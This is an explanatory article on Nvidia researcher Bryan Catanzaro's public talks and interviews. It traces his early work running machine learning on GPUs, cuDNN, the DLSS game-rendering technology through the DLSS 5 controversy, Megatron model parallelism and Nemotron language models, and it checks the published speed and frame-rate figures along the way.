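# Bryan Catanzaro's interviews, podcasts and conference talks

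## Catanzaro's career, his public appearances, and how machine learning came to GPUs

Bryan Catanzaro is a computer scientist and Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games that now do most of the world's AI training. Catanzaro's biography for the supercomputing conference SC18 lists two degrees from Brigham Young University. He started a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley in 2005, interned at Nvidia in 2008, and joined its research group after graduating in 2011. In 2014 he left for the Silicon Valley AI Lab of the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he worked with Andrew Ng and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He returned to Nvidia in 2016 to build an applied research lab. The lab later made DLSS, which uses AI to draw game images, and Megatron, software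 for training large language models. He is now one of three vice presidents in charge of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models. He speaks as an executive of a company that earns more when AI grows, which he freely mentions.

Two of his long conversations have full transcripts: *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, and *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better* (2025), an episode of NVIDIA's own podcast. He also gave two short written interviews, one to the conference organiser RE•WORK in 2017 and one about two years later for *Working AI*, a series from Ng's education company. The earliest recording is a student talk, *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (2008).

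Many of his other appearances are on podcasts. He discussed his lab on the Google Cloud Podcast (2018), how to split language models across many chips in TWIML's *Parallelism and Acceleration for Large Language Models with Bryan Catanzaro* (2021), and Nvidia's software in Big Technology Podcast's *NVIDIA's AI Moat & Origins*. UX Magazine's *The Mind Behind NVIDIA's AI Revolution* presents an episode of the podcast *Invisible Machines* and mentions an older keynote in which he asked librarians at Stanford to help categorise data for language models. Classmethod's *I picked up 7 interesting sessions from GTC 2026 on-demand sessions* is an attendee's account of GTC 2026, Nvidia's developer conference.

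Two sets of slides summarize the theme of his early talks. Catanzaro (2017), in *Accelerated Computing for AI*, ended by saying he wanted to "make human ingenuity the limiting factor" in AI research. Catanzaro (2018), in *Accelerated Computing for AI*, drew research as a loop in which a scientist has an idea, codes it, trains a model, tests it and invents the next one. Machines that are hard to program delay the coding, and slow machines delay the training. Better computing should remove both delays, so that research is limited only by how quickly scientists can invent.

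| Date | Host or event | Kind and subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | ICML, Helsinki | Talk on machine learning with GPUs | Video |
| January 2017 | RE•WORK Deep Learning Summit, San Francisco | Interview on GPUs and deep learning | Written interview |
| 28 October 2017 | Venue not shown | Talk, "Accelerated Computing for AI" | Catanzaro's slides |
| 21 March 2018 | Google Cloud Podcast | GPUs and his lab's research | Audio |
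| 7 December 2018 | Venue not shown | Talk, "Accelerated Computing for AI" | Catanzaro's slides |
| About 2019 | *Working AI* | Career and working methods | Written interview |
| 2019 | Stanford | Keynote to librarians on data for language models | Report only |
| April 2021 | Berkeley | Colloquium on deep learning in graphics, conversational AI and systems design | Report only |
| 5 August 2021 | TWIML | Megatron and parallel training | Recording |
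| September 2023 | Digital Foundry | Roundtable on AI in game graphics | Video |
| February 2024 | Big Technology Podcast | Nvidia's software and its turn to AI | Audio |
| January 2025 | CES, Las Vegas | DLSS | Video |
| August 2025 | *Invisible Machines* | Career and Nvidia's organisation | Recording |
| 24 September 2025, by Nvidia's own date | Nvidia AI Podcast, episode 278 | Nemotron, with Jonathan Cohen | Transcript |
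| Recorded January 2026 | Interconnects | Nemotron, Megatron and career | Transcript |
| March 2026 | GTC | Session on Nemotron | On-demand session, attendee's report |
| April 2026 | Axios | News interview | Report |
| July 2026 | The MAD Podcast | Podcast interview | Recording |
| August 2026 | ByteByteGo | Interview | Published interview |

### What a GPU does differently

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, works quickly through long sequences of varied steps. Much of its area goes to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to the circuits that control the order of operations. A GPU uses most of that area for arithmetic. This suits graphics, where the chip repeats nearly the same calculation for many pixels and few of those calculations depend on the results of others.

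Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) give figures for an early case in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, the paper behind Catanzaro's ICML talk. They used Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card that then cost $300 and had 128 small processors. They reported that the best GPUs had up to ten times the peak arithmetic speed of CPUs and more than ten times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. But a program has to supply thousands of threads, or separate streams of instructions, at the same time, or most of the chip sits idle.

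Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system for these chips, in the mid-2000s. It let programmers write such threads in a version of C++ instead of reformulating their problem as a drawing task. A programmer groups the threads into blocks of at most 512. Threads within a block share a small, fast memory and can wait for each other, while threads in different blocks can hardly communicate. In 2008 the programmer also had to copy data to and from the card by hand.

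Catanzaro traces his interest in machine learning on GPUs to a 2001 internship at Intel, where he designed circuits for future CPUs that were supposed to run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second. Intel never reached that speed because faster clocks made chips too hot. In 2008, the Intel processor that he and his Berkeley colleagues used as a baseline ran at 2.66 gigahertz. He concluded that future chips would have to give up some generality to gain speed. In *Interconnects*, he recalled then asking which applications would have an "infinite need for more computing". The work also had to be divisible into many parts that could run in parallel. Machine learning seemed to fit, although he remembers it more or less working only inside Google at the time.

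Evidence from the time supports Catanzaro's account of his reasoning, which hindsight could have made neater. He co-wrote a 2006 Berkeley report on the coming shift to parallel computing with ten others, and the 2008 paper includes a plain warning that programs without parallelism would stop speeding up at the old rate. Later hardware confirmed this. In his RE•WORK interview he described Nvidia's largest GPU of 2017, which could do 3,840 operations in each clock cycle and 10.6 trillion a second. It had thirty times as many arithmetic units as the 8800 GTX and about thirty times the peak speed, so almost none of the gain came from a faster clock.

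### Fifteen minutes and a factor of 200

In 2006 David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, visited Berkeley and encouraged people there to try CUDA. Catanzaro was building machine-learning hardware on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture, and had been working hard on one part of the training procedure for a support vector machine. After rewriting that part in CUDA, he gave up the FPGAs. He said in *Interconnects* that the rewrite took "like fifteen minutes" and that the new code ran about 200 times faster than his single-threaded CPU code, which used only one processor core.

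A support vector machine sorts items into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training it means choosing a weight $\alpha_i$ for each of the $l$ training examples so as to maximise

$$F(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i-\tfrac12\,\alpha^{T}Q\,\alpha, \qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\quad y^{T}\alpha=0.$$

Here $y_i$ is the example's class, $+1$ or $-1$. In each entry $Q_{ij}=y_iy_j\Phi(x_i,x_j)$, $\Phi$ measures how similar two examples are, and $C$ sets how strongly training favors fitting every example. The method that Catanzaro and colleagues used changes only two weights at a time. After each change, it updates a running error for every example, then searches those errors for the next pair. The updates do not depend on one another, so the Berkeley group gave each example its own thread. The search runs in two stages, first within each block of threads and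 then across the blocks.

They compared the result with LIBSVM, a standard CPU program, on six datasets. They also wrote a better CPU program for classification, which means applying a trained machine to new examples.

| Dataset | Training, GPU against LIBSVM | Classification, GPU against LIBSVM | Classification, GPU against improved CPU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.4× | 106.6× | 13.0× |
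| Web | 14.8× | 100.5× | 14.8× |
| MNIST | 35.1× | 138.3× | 4.9× |
| USPS | 8.8× | 81.1× | 23.9× |
| Forest | 32.9× | not reported | not reported |
| Face | 20.8× | 126.0× | 7.4× |

These are large gains. On Forest, the biggest dataset, training time fell from over 18 hours to 34 minutes. But the order of the datasets reverses between the last two columns. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the GPU has its largest advantage over LIBSVM and its smallest over decent CPU code, because the rewrite alone made the CPU 28 times faster. Much of the headline figure therefore came from how badly LIBSVM suited the data. The group did not compare GPU training with rewritten CPU code, so the speedups of 9 to 35 times they report for training may also overstate the GPU's advantage.

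The factor of 200 is compatible with all this, as long as it stays attached to one piece of code. If a program spends a share $p$ of its time in a piece that becomes 200 times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole program speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/200}.$$

An overall speedup of 35 times requires the accelerated part to account for about 98% of the original running time, and a speedup of 9 times requires about 89%. Those shares are plausible because the similarity calculations make up most of the work. The chip had a hardware advantage of roughly ten times, which cannot alone explain the size of the speedup. Much of the remainder was probably due to the slowness of single-threaded code. *A GPU-Tailored Approach for Training Kernelized SVMs* presents a library developed after the Berkeley program and reports that it ran up to several times faster than earlier GPU versions, which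 the paper describes as mostly direct translations of methods designed for CPUs.

The fifteen minutes may have mattered more than the 200. FPGAs were fast too, but he had been stuck on that piece for some time, and a researcher can try few ideas on a machine that takes weeks to program. He included this coding delay in the loop he drew for audiences a decade later.

### Years of little interest

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper in 2008, but Catanzaro did not feel welcome there. At dinner in Helsinki, he told other researchers that he wanted to help people train bigger models on more data, and some of them asked why he had come. He told the story in *Working AI* and repeated it with little change in *Interconnects* seven years later. The field valued new mathematics at the time, and people who trained models at all might do it on a laptop.

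He was less alone than the anecdote suggests. NVIDIA's *Why GPUs Are Great for AI* credits a three-person team under Ng at Stanford with using two GPUs to achieve a 70-fold speed-up over CPUs on a model with 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. NVIDIA dates the team's paper to the same year.

Catanzaro says that when he arrived at Nvidia as an intern, nobody else there was building machine-learning models on the company's chips, and that for years he could not interest the wider company in the work. He told RE•WORK that neural networks were out of favour when he was a student, so he worked on other methods until deep learning started to give startling results.

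After joining Nvidia in 2011, Catanzaro worked with Ng's Stanford group, and this collaboration produced the comparison that got the company's attention. Google Brain, a research project at Google, had trained a network on images from YouTube until it learned to recognise cats and faces. In *Working AI*, Catanzaro said that three GPU servers could replace the 1,000 CPU servers used for such training. In *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compares 12 GPUs with 2,000 CPUs. A Tom's Hardware report on a 2014 Nvidia keynote, *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, puts the Google system at 1,000 servers with 16,000 processor cores. The three versions agree if each GPU server held four GPUs and each CPU server held two eight-core chips. They don't show that one GPU was worth 167 CPUs in general, because work spread over 1,000 machines loses time to communication,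 and Catanzaro gave part of the credit to efficient software.

### AlexNet and the turn inside Nvidia

The result that changed most minds came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, working in Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a huge margin. Their network, AlexNet, learned from about a million labelled pictures, while its rivals relied on rules that vision experts had written by hand. Training took several days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, according to NVIDIA's *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*. Catanzaro did not work on AlexNet and does not claim to have done so.

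In *Interconnects*, Catanzaro called AlexNet very much a result of Nvidia's support for open research in parallel computing and AI. CUDA did make the work easier, and Nvidia had promoted it to universities from the start, but there is less evidence that the company supported neural networks in particular. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Stephen Witt's book about Huang, Hinton sometimes could not get Nvidia to answer his emails around 2009.

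The journalist Witt describes what happened next in a book extract that Air Mail published in April 2025. Early in 2013 Catanzaro showed Nvidia's software team a prototype library for running neural networks on GPUs, and they criticized it harshly. He then went to Huang, who spent a weekend reading about AI and by the middle of the year was calling the project the most important in the company's twenty-year history. Huang had written "OIALO" on his whiteboard, for "Once in a Lifetime Opportunity". Catanzaro's own accounts don't contradict Witt's, but they leave out the rejection and his appeal to Huang over the software team's heads. In *Working AI*, he says that the Stanford result attracted attention and Nvidia decided to turn his library into a product. In *Interconnects*, he says that the company suddenly asked itself what it knew about deep learning and found that he had been doing it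 for years.

Catanzaro had asked for support for a library, and Huang made the decision to stake Nvidia's future on AI. Catanzaro told The New Yorker (*The Chosen Chip*, 2023) that he had doubts about that decision because the field had disappointed its backers before: "I didn't want him to fall into the same trap". He now says that Huang was right.

Others divide the credit differently. Kirk told Witt that Huang was the first to see what AI could be, which seems generous because one of Huang's own researchers had just made the case to him. In 2016, Huang gave the scientific credit to Hinton, Ng and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of networks for images, and named Catanzaro as Ng's partner at Nvidia. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie places Catanzaro's work at Berkeley alongside the Toronto group's. In *The story of AI at Nvidia and the man behind it*, Peddie also credits Catanzaro with starting Berkeley's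 parallel computing lab. That appears to be a mistake, since Catanzaro was a graduate student and his co-authors on the 2006 report included senior professors. It is safer to say that he was among the first to run machine learning on GPUs and was the person inside Nvidia with a working prototype when the company needed one.

### What cuDNN added

Nvidia's engineers turned the prototype into cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for neural networks. Catanzaro had left Nvidia by the time *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley et al., 2014) described the library, and he is listed sixth of seven authors, with a Baidu address. Jonathan Cohen, who now leads Nemotron with him, is also a co-author.

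The hard part was convolution, the main operation in networks for images. A convolution slides small filters across a picture and, at each position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels beneath and adds up the products. GPUs are most efficient when multiplying large matrices, and a programmer can turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication by copying out the patch of pixels under every filter position. This uses a lot of memory because neighbouring patches overlap, so the same pixel gets copied many times. In the first of the paper's test layers, 128 small colour images take up about 25 megabytes, and the matrix of copied patches would need about 2.6 gigabytes. cuDNN avoids storing the whole matrix by assembling and multiplying one tile at a time in the chip's fast memory, starting on the next tile while the arithmetic is still running.

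The measured gains were modest compared with the figures from 2008. Caffe, a popular program for training image networks, ran 36% faster with cuDNN on a standard model. Chetlur and colleagues measured cuDNN at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, the GPU code that Krizhevsky had written, so cuDNN was sometimes slower. Both comparisons were between GPU programs, and most leading entrants in image recognition had already moved to GPUs.

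Before cuDNN, each group of researchers had to write its own routines and retune them for every new generation of chip. The same cuDNN code reached 23 to 35% of peak speed on one Nvidia card and 30 to 51% on a newer design, with no retuning by the user. It also let people train standard image networks without writing any parallel code, but it tied their work more closely to Nvidia. "cuDNN: Efficient Primitives for Deep Learning" notes that other companies could implement the same routines for other chips, but Nvidia's version ran on Nvidia chips.

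### Baidu and the return

Catanzaro left Nvidia in 2014, just as his campaign inside the company was succeeding, because he wanted to learn from people who applied AI to business problems. At Baidu he worked on speech recognition. He co-wrote the Deep Speech 2 paper with many others, describing a system that learned both English and Mandarin with a single algorithm. Baidu was an Nvidia customer, and at Nvidia's 2016 conference he told SiliconANGLE (2016) that the company's new chips would help Baidu "churn through more data and more quickly".

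Later that year Huang asked him back. Catanzaro had run into limits on what he could do in California for a Chinese company, but he hesitated because he wondered whether Nvidia had already done most of its growing, with about ten companies working on rivals to the GPU and Google already using its own AI chip. He decided to trust the people he knew at Nvidia. He started the new lab alone, and it grew to 40 researchers in three years. He told RE•WORK in 2017 that its purpose was to apply deep learning to Nvidia's own problems, after years of selling others the means to do so. Computer graphics was the oldest of those problems.

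## How AI came to draw most of the pixels in games

The new lab's best-known product is DLSS, short for Deep Learning Super Sampling, which Nvidia first released in 2018. A 4K picture has 8.3 million pixels, and a game has to produce a new picture every few milliseconds. With DLSS, the game calculates only some of the pixels and neural networks supply the rest. Catanzaro says that with DLSS 4, which Nvidia launched in January 2025, AI draws 15 of every 16 pixels.

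He has explained the technology mostly to Digital Foundry, an outlet that tests game graphics. He joined its roundtable in September 2023 and gave it an interview in January 2025 at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show. He also led a press session at the show.

### Three jobs for a neural network

The oldest part of DLSS is super resolution, in which the game renders a small picture and a network builds a larger one from it. In the common "performance" mode, the network doubles the width and height, so the game renders a quarter of the pixels. The game also shifts its sampling points slightly each frame and supplies motion vectors, which record how far each surface has moved. These let the network reuse samples from earlier frames that are still valid, so it doesn't have to generate all the missing pixels from the current frame alone. If it keeps an old sample too long, a moving object trails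 a faint copy of itself, which is called ghosting.

DLSS 3 added frame generation in 2022, using a network to draw one new frame between two rendered ones. DLSS 4 draws up to three. According to NVIDIA, the lab reduced the computation this takes by splitting the network in two. The larger part runs once for each pair of rendered frames, and a much smaller part runs once for each new frame. Generating a 4K frame took about 3.25 milliseconds on the best card of the previous generation and takes about 1 millisecond on its successor, though some of that gain comes from the newer card. Motion vectors describe solid objects well but shadows, reflections and on-screen text badly, so the network has to learn when to ignore the vectors.

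DLSS 3.5 introduced ray reconstruction in 2023 to clean up path-traced images. Path tracing, the most realistic way to light a scene, simulates rays of light bouncing around it. A clean image can need tens of thousands of samples per pixel, but there is time for very few while a game is running, so the picture is grainy. Older programs removed the grain with rules that experts tuned by hand for each game. They did this before the picture was enlarged, which left reflections blurry. Ray reconstruction uses a single neural network to remove the grain and enlarge the picture together.

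### Counting the pixels

Suppose super resolution multiplies each side of the picture by $s$, and the screen shows $k$ frames for every one that the game renders. The game then renders this share of the pixels on the screen:

$$\frac{1}{s^{2}k}$$

In performance mode, $s=2$. DLSS 4 can show four frames for each rendered one, so the rendered share is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, and AI draws the other fifteen sixteenths. DLSS 4.5 followed in January 2026. NVIDIA says AI draws 23 of every 24 pixels with this version, which follows from showing six frames for each rendered one.

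| Version | Frames shown per rendered frame | Rendered share | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 2 (2020) | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| DLSS 3 (2022) | 2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| DLSS 4 (2025) | 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| DLSS 4.5 (2026) | 6 | 1/24 | 23/24 |

The share of pixels drawn by AI depends on the settings. In "quality" mode, upscaling multiplies each side of the image by only about 1.5, so with four frames shown for each rendered one, the game renders about a ninth of the pixels. The AI share is a better measure of how much rendering the game avoids than of how much the AI makes up, because in a scene that hardly moves, an "AI" pixel may be based on several rendered samples from earlier frames.

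### Six years of looking for failures

At CES 2025 Catanzaro told journalists that a supercomputer at Nvidia had been running around the clock for six years to improve DLSS. It had thousands of the company's latest GPUs, according to AleksandarK (2025), in *NVIDIA Reveals Secret Weapon Behind DLSS Evolution*. Most of the work he described was finding places in games where the picture ghosts, flickers or blurs, and trying to find out why the model made those errors. His team then adds examples to the training data, retrains the model and tests it on hundreds of games. This is the research loop from his early talks, run on a very large machine, and it explains why DLSS could improve on cards people already owned.

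By then the lab had also switched super resolution and ray reconstruction from convolutional networks to transformers, the design behind language models, starting with DLSS 4. Convolutional networks mainly use neighbouring pixels, while a transformer calculates how much weight each part of its input should give to other parts, including distant ones. That suits path tracing, where the useful samples for a pixel may be far away in the picture or several frames back.

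Catanzaro told Digital Foundry that the transformers were smarter and could learn from larger datasets, which reduced shimmering and ghosting (Palumbo, *NVIDIA DLSS Boss Doesn’t Rule Out Possible Frame Generation Support*, 2025). The lab's account of ray reconstruction supports him on the data. When researchers gave the convolutional network more examples, it reached a limit and produced ghosts and smears like brushstrokes. The transformer has twice as many parameters and does four times as much computation in a similar time, partly because it uses less precise arithmetic that recent Nvidia chips handle quickly. DLSS 4.5 added a second, more computationally demanding transformer. In a talk at CES 2026, Catanzaro credited it with "greater context awareness of every scene" (GamesBeat, *Nvidia’s DLSS 4.5 shows how AI upscaling is reshaping the future*, 2026).

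### Fake frames

Many players call generated frames "fake frames". At Digital Foundry's roundtable (2023) with Jakub Knapik, the art director of the studio behind *Cyberpunk 2077*, Catanzaro countered that "Native rendering is fake frames", as quoted by TechPowerUp.

His argument starts from rasterisation, the usual way games draw pictures without AI. It projects 3D shapes onto the screen and then imitates light with tricks. For example, a puddle may reflect only what is already on the screen, so a reflection can vanish when the player looks down. Path tracing calculates shadows and reflections from the behaviour of light, but no gaming card can do it at 4K and full speed without help from DLSS. He therefore considers a path-traced frame with DLSS more real than a native frame with rasterised light. Palumbo set out this comparison in *DLSS 3.5 Frames with Path Tracing Are More Real Than Native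 Rendering*.

This is a good argument for super resolution and ray reconstruction. The lab can compare their output with a slow, nearly perfect rendering of the same scene, so "more real" has a fairly clear meaning. The argument is weaker for frame generation, because players' main complaint about it is how the game feels.

Digital Trends calculates that at 60 rendered frames a second, frames are 16.6 milliseconds apart, and that if DLSS 4 adds three generated frames between each pair, the screen shows 240 frames a second, 4.2 milliseconds apart. The game still responds to the player only in the rendered frames. Frame generation also adds a little delay, because the GPU has to finish the later rendered frame before it can generate the ones shown before it.

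Nvidia replies that the whole DLSS package makes games more responsive. The company reported that DLSS 4 increased performance more than eightfold in a *Cyberpunk 2077* scene and halved the delay. Those results are consistent if frame generation multiplied performance by four and faster rendering multiplied it by two, because only faster rendering makes the controls feel quicker.

The slides for his CES session, Catanzaro (2025), *RTX Neural Rendering*, use a more flattering comparison. Without AI, one GPU renders 35 frames a second at 4K with a delay of 140 milliseconds, or 110 frames at 1080p with 50 milliseconds. With DLSS it reaches 250 frames at 4K with 35 milliseconds, which the slides present as a tenfold leap. If the GPU rendered one frame in four, it rendered about 62 a second. That is well below the 110 at 1080p, where the delay was longer, so the rendering rate can't account for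 the 35 milliseconds. Much of the reduction in delay probably came from Reflex, separate Nvidia software that shortens the queue of frames waiting for the GPU and that players can use without generating frames.

### The DLSS 10 forecast

At the roundtable, Catanzaro also predicted that some future version of DLSS, perhaps DLSS 10, would be a "completely neural rendering system that interfaces with a game engine", as quoted in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Is Already Teasing DLSS 10*. The engine is the program that keeps track of where everything is and what the rules are. It would pass that information to a neural network, which would draw the entire picture.

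Catanzaro recalled an early example of neural rendering in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Predicts DLSS 10 Will Offer Full Neural Rendering*. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Nvidia showed a world that a network drew in real time from an engine's description of the scene. He admitted that it looked much worse than *Cyberpunk*. He placed DLSS 10 in the "far, far" future, but TechSpot reported it as "a few years" away.

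Catanzaro thought that teams of artists would still use engines, because they need to control a game's places and stories to keep them coherent. He did not believe that someone could type a paragraph asking for a cyberpunk game and get one as good as *Cyberpunk 2077*, but he hoped that neural rendering would make such worlds cheaper to build.

### How DLSS 5 compares

Nvidia announced DLSS 5 on 16 March 2026. It changes the look of the picture, whereas earlier versions improved speed and sharpness. A neural network adds lighting and material effects that the game didn't calculate, such as the glow of light through an ear or hair.

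NVIDIA's paper *DLSS 5* describes a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to make images by removing noise. Image generators usually need many steps to do this, but DLSS 5 takes one. Its inputs are the frame the game has just rendered, the motion vectors, information carried over from earlier frames, and settings chosen by artists. During training, the lab also used data from the engine, such as surface colours, to penalise images that strayed from the scene. The same inputs always give the same output, so a face should not change at random between frames.

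DLSS 5 does about half of what was forecast for DLSS 10. A generative network now sets the final value of every pixel, so the old count of 23 in 24 pixels drawn by AI is somewhat less relevant, but the network starts from a finished image. Peddie (2026), in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*, stresses that conventional rendering still establishes the shapes, textures and movement, and that a crude texture stays crude after the network processes it.

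Research systems have gone further. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026) presents AlayaRenderer-Flash, which draws the picture from an engine's raw records of the surfaces in view. Its developers cut the process from 50 steps to four. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), it reaches 31.5 frames a second at 832 by 448 pixels on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A 4K picture has 22 times as many pixels, so the system is still far from running in 4K on a home computer. Even so, its design is very close to the one Catanzaro described, and it appeared only three years after he called that design remote. It also fits his view of prompts so far, because a player can change the appearance of the world with text while the engine still handles the geometry, physics and rules.

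### Who decides how a game looks

Many players and developers disliked the March demonstration, objecting that DLSS 5 overrode the games' art direction. Thacker (2026) reports complaints that it changed characters' faces too much or made them look plastic, and notes that in images of a football game it moved the folds in players' shirts and the people in the background. Digital Foundry was much more impressed, and its founder called the demo astonishing (Palumbo, 2026).

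Catanzaro does not appear to have commented publicly on DLSS 5. Edward Liu, a director of applied deep learning research at Nvidia, presented it in the launch video, and Jensen Huang answered the critics. Huang called them "completely wrong", according to VGC's *‘They’re completely wrong’* (2026), and said developers had direct control over the effect. The publisher Bethesda promised that its artists would adjust the result, according to Insider Gaming. However, a studio can consent without its artists' agreement. One developer at Ubisoft, whose game appeared in the demonstration, said the team there learned of it at the same time as the public.

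DLSS 5 does not change a game's 3D models, as Nvidia's defenders often say, but outlines may still shift in the final picture, and the shirts suggest that some did in March. Catanzaro's argument from 2023 does not help defend DLSS 5 either. Super resolution has a correct answer, which is the picture the game would have drawn with more time. The paper describes DLSS 5 as the first version that does not reconstruct such a picture, so somebody has to decide what the right result is.

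At the graphics conference SIGGRAPH in July, Nvidia responded with tools for artists under the slogan "AI expanding graphics", as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists*. Developers can choose among several models and set separate strengths for fine detail and for overall colour and light. Setting the colour and light strength to zero keeps the game's original colours. Developers can also use masks to protect a face or any other part of the scene, while players can only turn DLSS 5 on or off.

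The controls seem to work, at least in that studios use them with restraint. Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 AI in Hogwarts Legacy* found the effect in that game "surprisingly subtle". But the controls don't stop modders, who have added DLSS 5 to many games without asking their developers.

### What it costs, and where it runs

DLSS 5 launched with the basketball game *NBA 2K27* on 3 September 2026, and the argument shifted from faces to frame rates. Nvidia advertised 370 frames a second at 4K on its fastest card, the RTX 5090, against 240 with DLSS off. Hassam Nasir pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27* that the larger number included five generated frames for every rendered one. With the full DLSS package on, the game rendered only about 61 frames a second, at 1080p, which was a quarter of the rate with DLSS off.

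Peddie did the same division and added that Nvidia had not published a test of DLSS 5 on its own. The frame rates allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to run. At 240 frames a second, a native 4K frame takes 4.2 milliseconds. At 61 rendered frames a second, each takes about 16 milliseconds, or 12 more. Generating five frames at the 1 millisecond each that Nvidia gave for DLSS 4 would use 5 of those 12. That leaves 7 milliseconds or more for DLSS 5 and the upscaling, compared with the 4.2 the game needed to render the whole scene natively.

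Nvidia has quickly reduced the computing power required. The March demonstration needed two RTX 5090s, and the September release ran on one. In October, Nvidia announced a model that it said was twice as fast (*DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark*, 2026).

On 4 November, *NBA 2K27* was still the only game with official DLSS 5 support, according to GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games*. *Hogwarts Legacy* was due the next day, *War Thunder* in the middle of the month and *Where Winds Meet* on 23 November. Reports differ on which cards support it. GamesRadar+ mentions both the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series, but HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvidia DLSS 5* (2026) lists only the RTX 50 series, the new RTX Spark computers and Nvidia's streaming service. HardverFokusz.hu's list is probably right for November, since Nvidia had promised in September to bring DLSS 5 to RTX 40 cards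 but had not given a date.

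## How Nvidia trains language models and why it gives them away

Catanzaro's lab built Megatron, software for training very large transformers. He named it after the "biggest and baddest" of the Transformers toy robots. Nvidia open-sourced Megatron in 2019 and now uses it to train its Nemotron models.

On Interconnects, Catanzaro said he had wanted to answer other companies that claimed in 2017 that transformers could only be built without Nvidia. He remembered official blog posts that made this claim and were later withdrawn, but he named neither the companies nor the posts. If anyone did claim this, they were wrong from the start, because *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, reports training on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The larger models took three and a half days to train. These were small translation models, though, so a rival could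 still have argued that much larger ones needed other hardware.

### Splitting one model across many GPUs

Training a model takes far more memory than storing the finished one, because the program keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 133 gigabytes for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but the GPUs Nvidia used in 2019 had 32 gigabytes each. The simplest way to use many GPUs is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to learn from, but this doesn't work when a copy is too big for one GPU's memory.

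Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, solved this by splitting the matrices inside each layer. Part of a transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$. With two GPUs, Megatron cuts $A$ into columns and $B$ into rows:

$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each GPU calculates one term, and the two communicate only to add the terms together. Cutting $A$ into rows would require them to communicate before applying $f$, because $f$ of a sum is not the sum of the $f$s. The attention part of the layer already consists of independent "heads", so each GPU computes some of them. A whole layer needs only two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

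The team split the 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs and ran 64 copies, using 512 GPUs. Together the GPUs did 15.1 quadrillion operations a second. A single GPU training a smaller model did 39 trillion a second, so 512 at that rate would have done about 20 quadrillion. The actual speed was about 76% of that, which matches the scaling efficiency in the paper's abstract, although the figure in its results section is 74%.

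Scaling efficiency looks better when the single GPU used as the baseline is slow. Here that GPU ran at 30% of its theoretical peak, so the full cluster reached only about 23%. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reported 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs, running training steps on a model with a trillion parameters. That is a bigger improvement than the scaling figures alone suggest. They combined Megatron's method with pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different GPUs.

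Megatron was also hard to use. Catanzaro admits he was trying to show off Nvidia's systems and hadn't thought about usability. Four teams now share the engineering. He says much of Nvidia's software is still so cumbersome that people give up before they get the speed they paid for. This is the same coding delay he described in his early talks.

### Intelligence per second

Catanzaro thinks people should judge a model by its "intelligence per second", which counts how fast it thinks and trains as well as how capable it is. He hasn't given a formula for this. He told ByteByteGo that "the fastest model is the smartest model". He reasons that a faster model can learn from more text in the same training time, practise on more tasks afterwards, and think longer about a question for the same cost.

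There is good evidence for the last step. Nvidia's engineers let a recent model make several attempts at a task in parallel and check its own work. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on the programming test DeepSWE. A model that needs less compute per attempt can make more attempts with the same total compute.

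Still, the slogan goes too far, because very small models are fast but can't answer many questions however long they think. Speed is also hard to measure in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Catanzaro's colleague Jonathan Cohen said on Nvidia's podcast that a model that reaches the same answer in 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 is effectively five times faster. A model that produces fewer tokens per second can therefore finish first, and the throughput figures that Nvidia advertises don't capture this.

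Nemotron gets much of its speed from mixing two kinds of layer. An attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. A Mamba layer processes the text once and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. Going from 8,000 tokens to a million takes 125 times as much work in a Mamba layer and about 15,600 times as many comparisons in an attention layer. Nemotron uses mostly Mamba layers, but because their fixed memory loses details, it also has a few attention layers that can retrieve an exact fact from earlier in the text.

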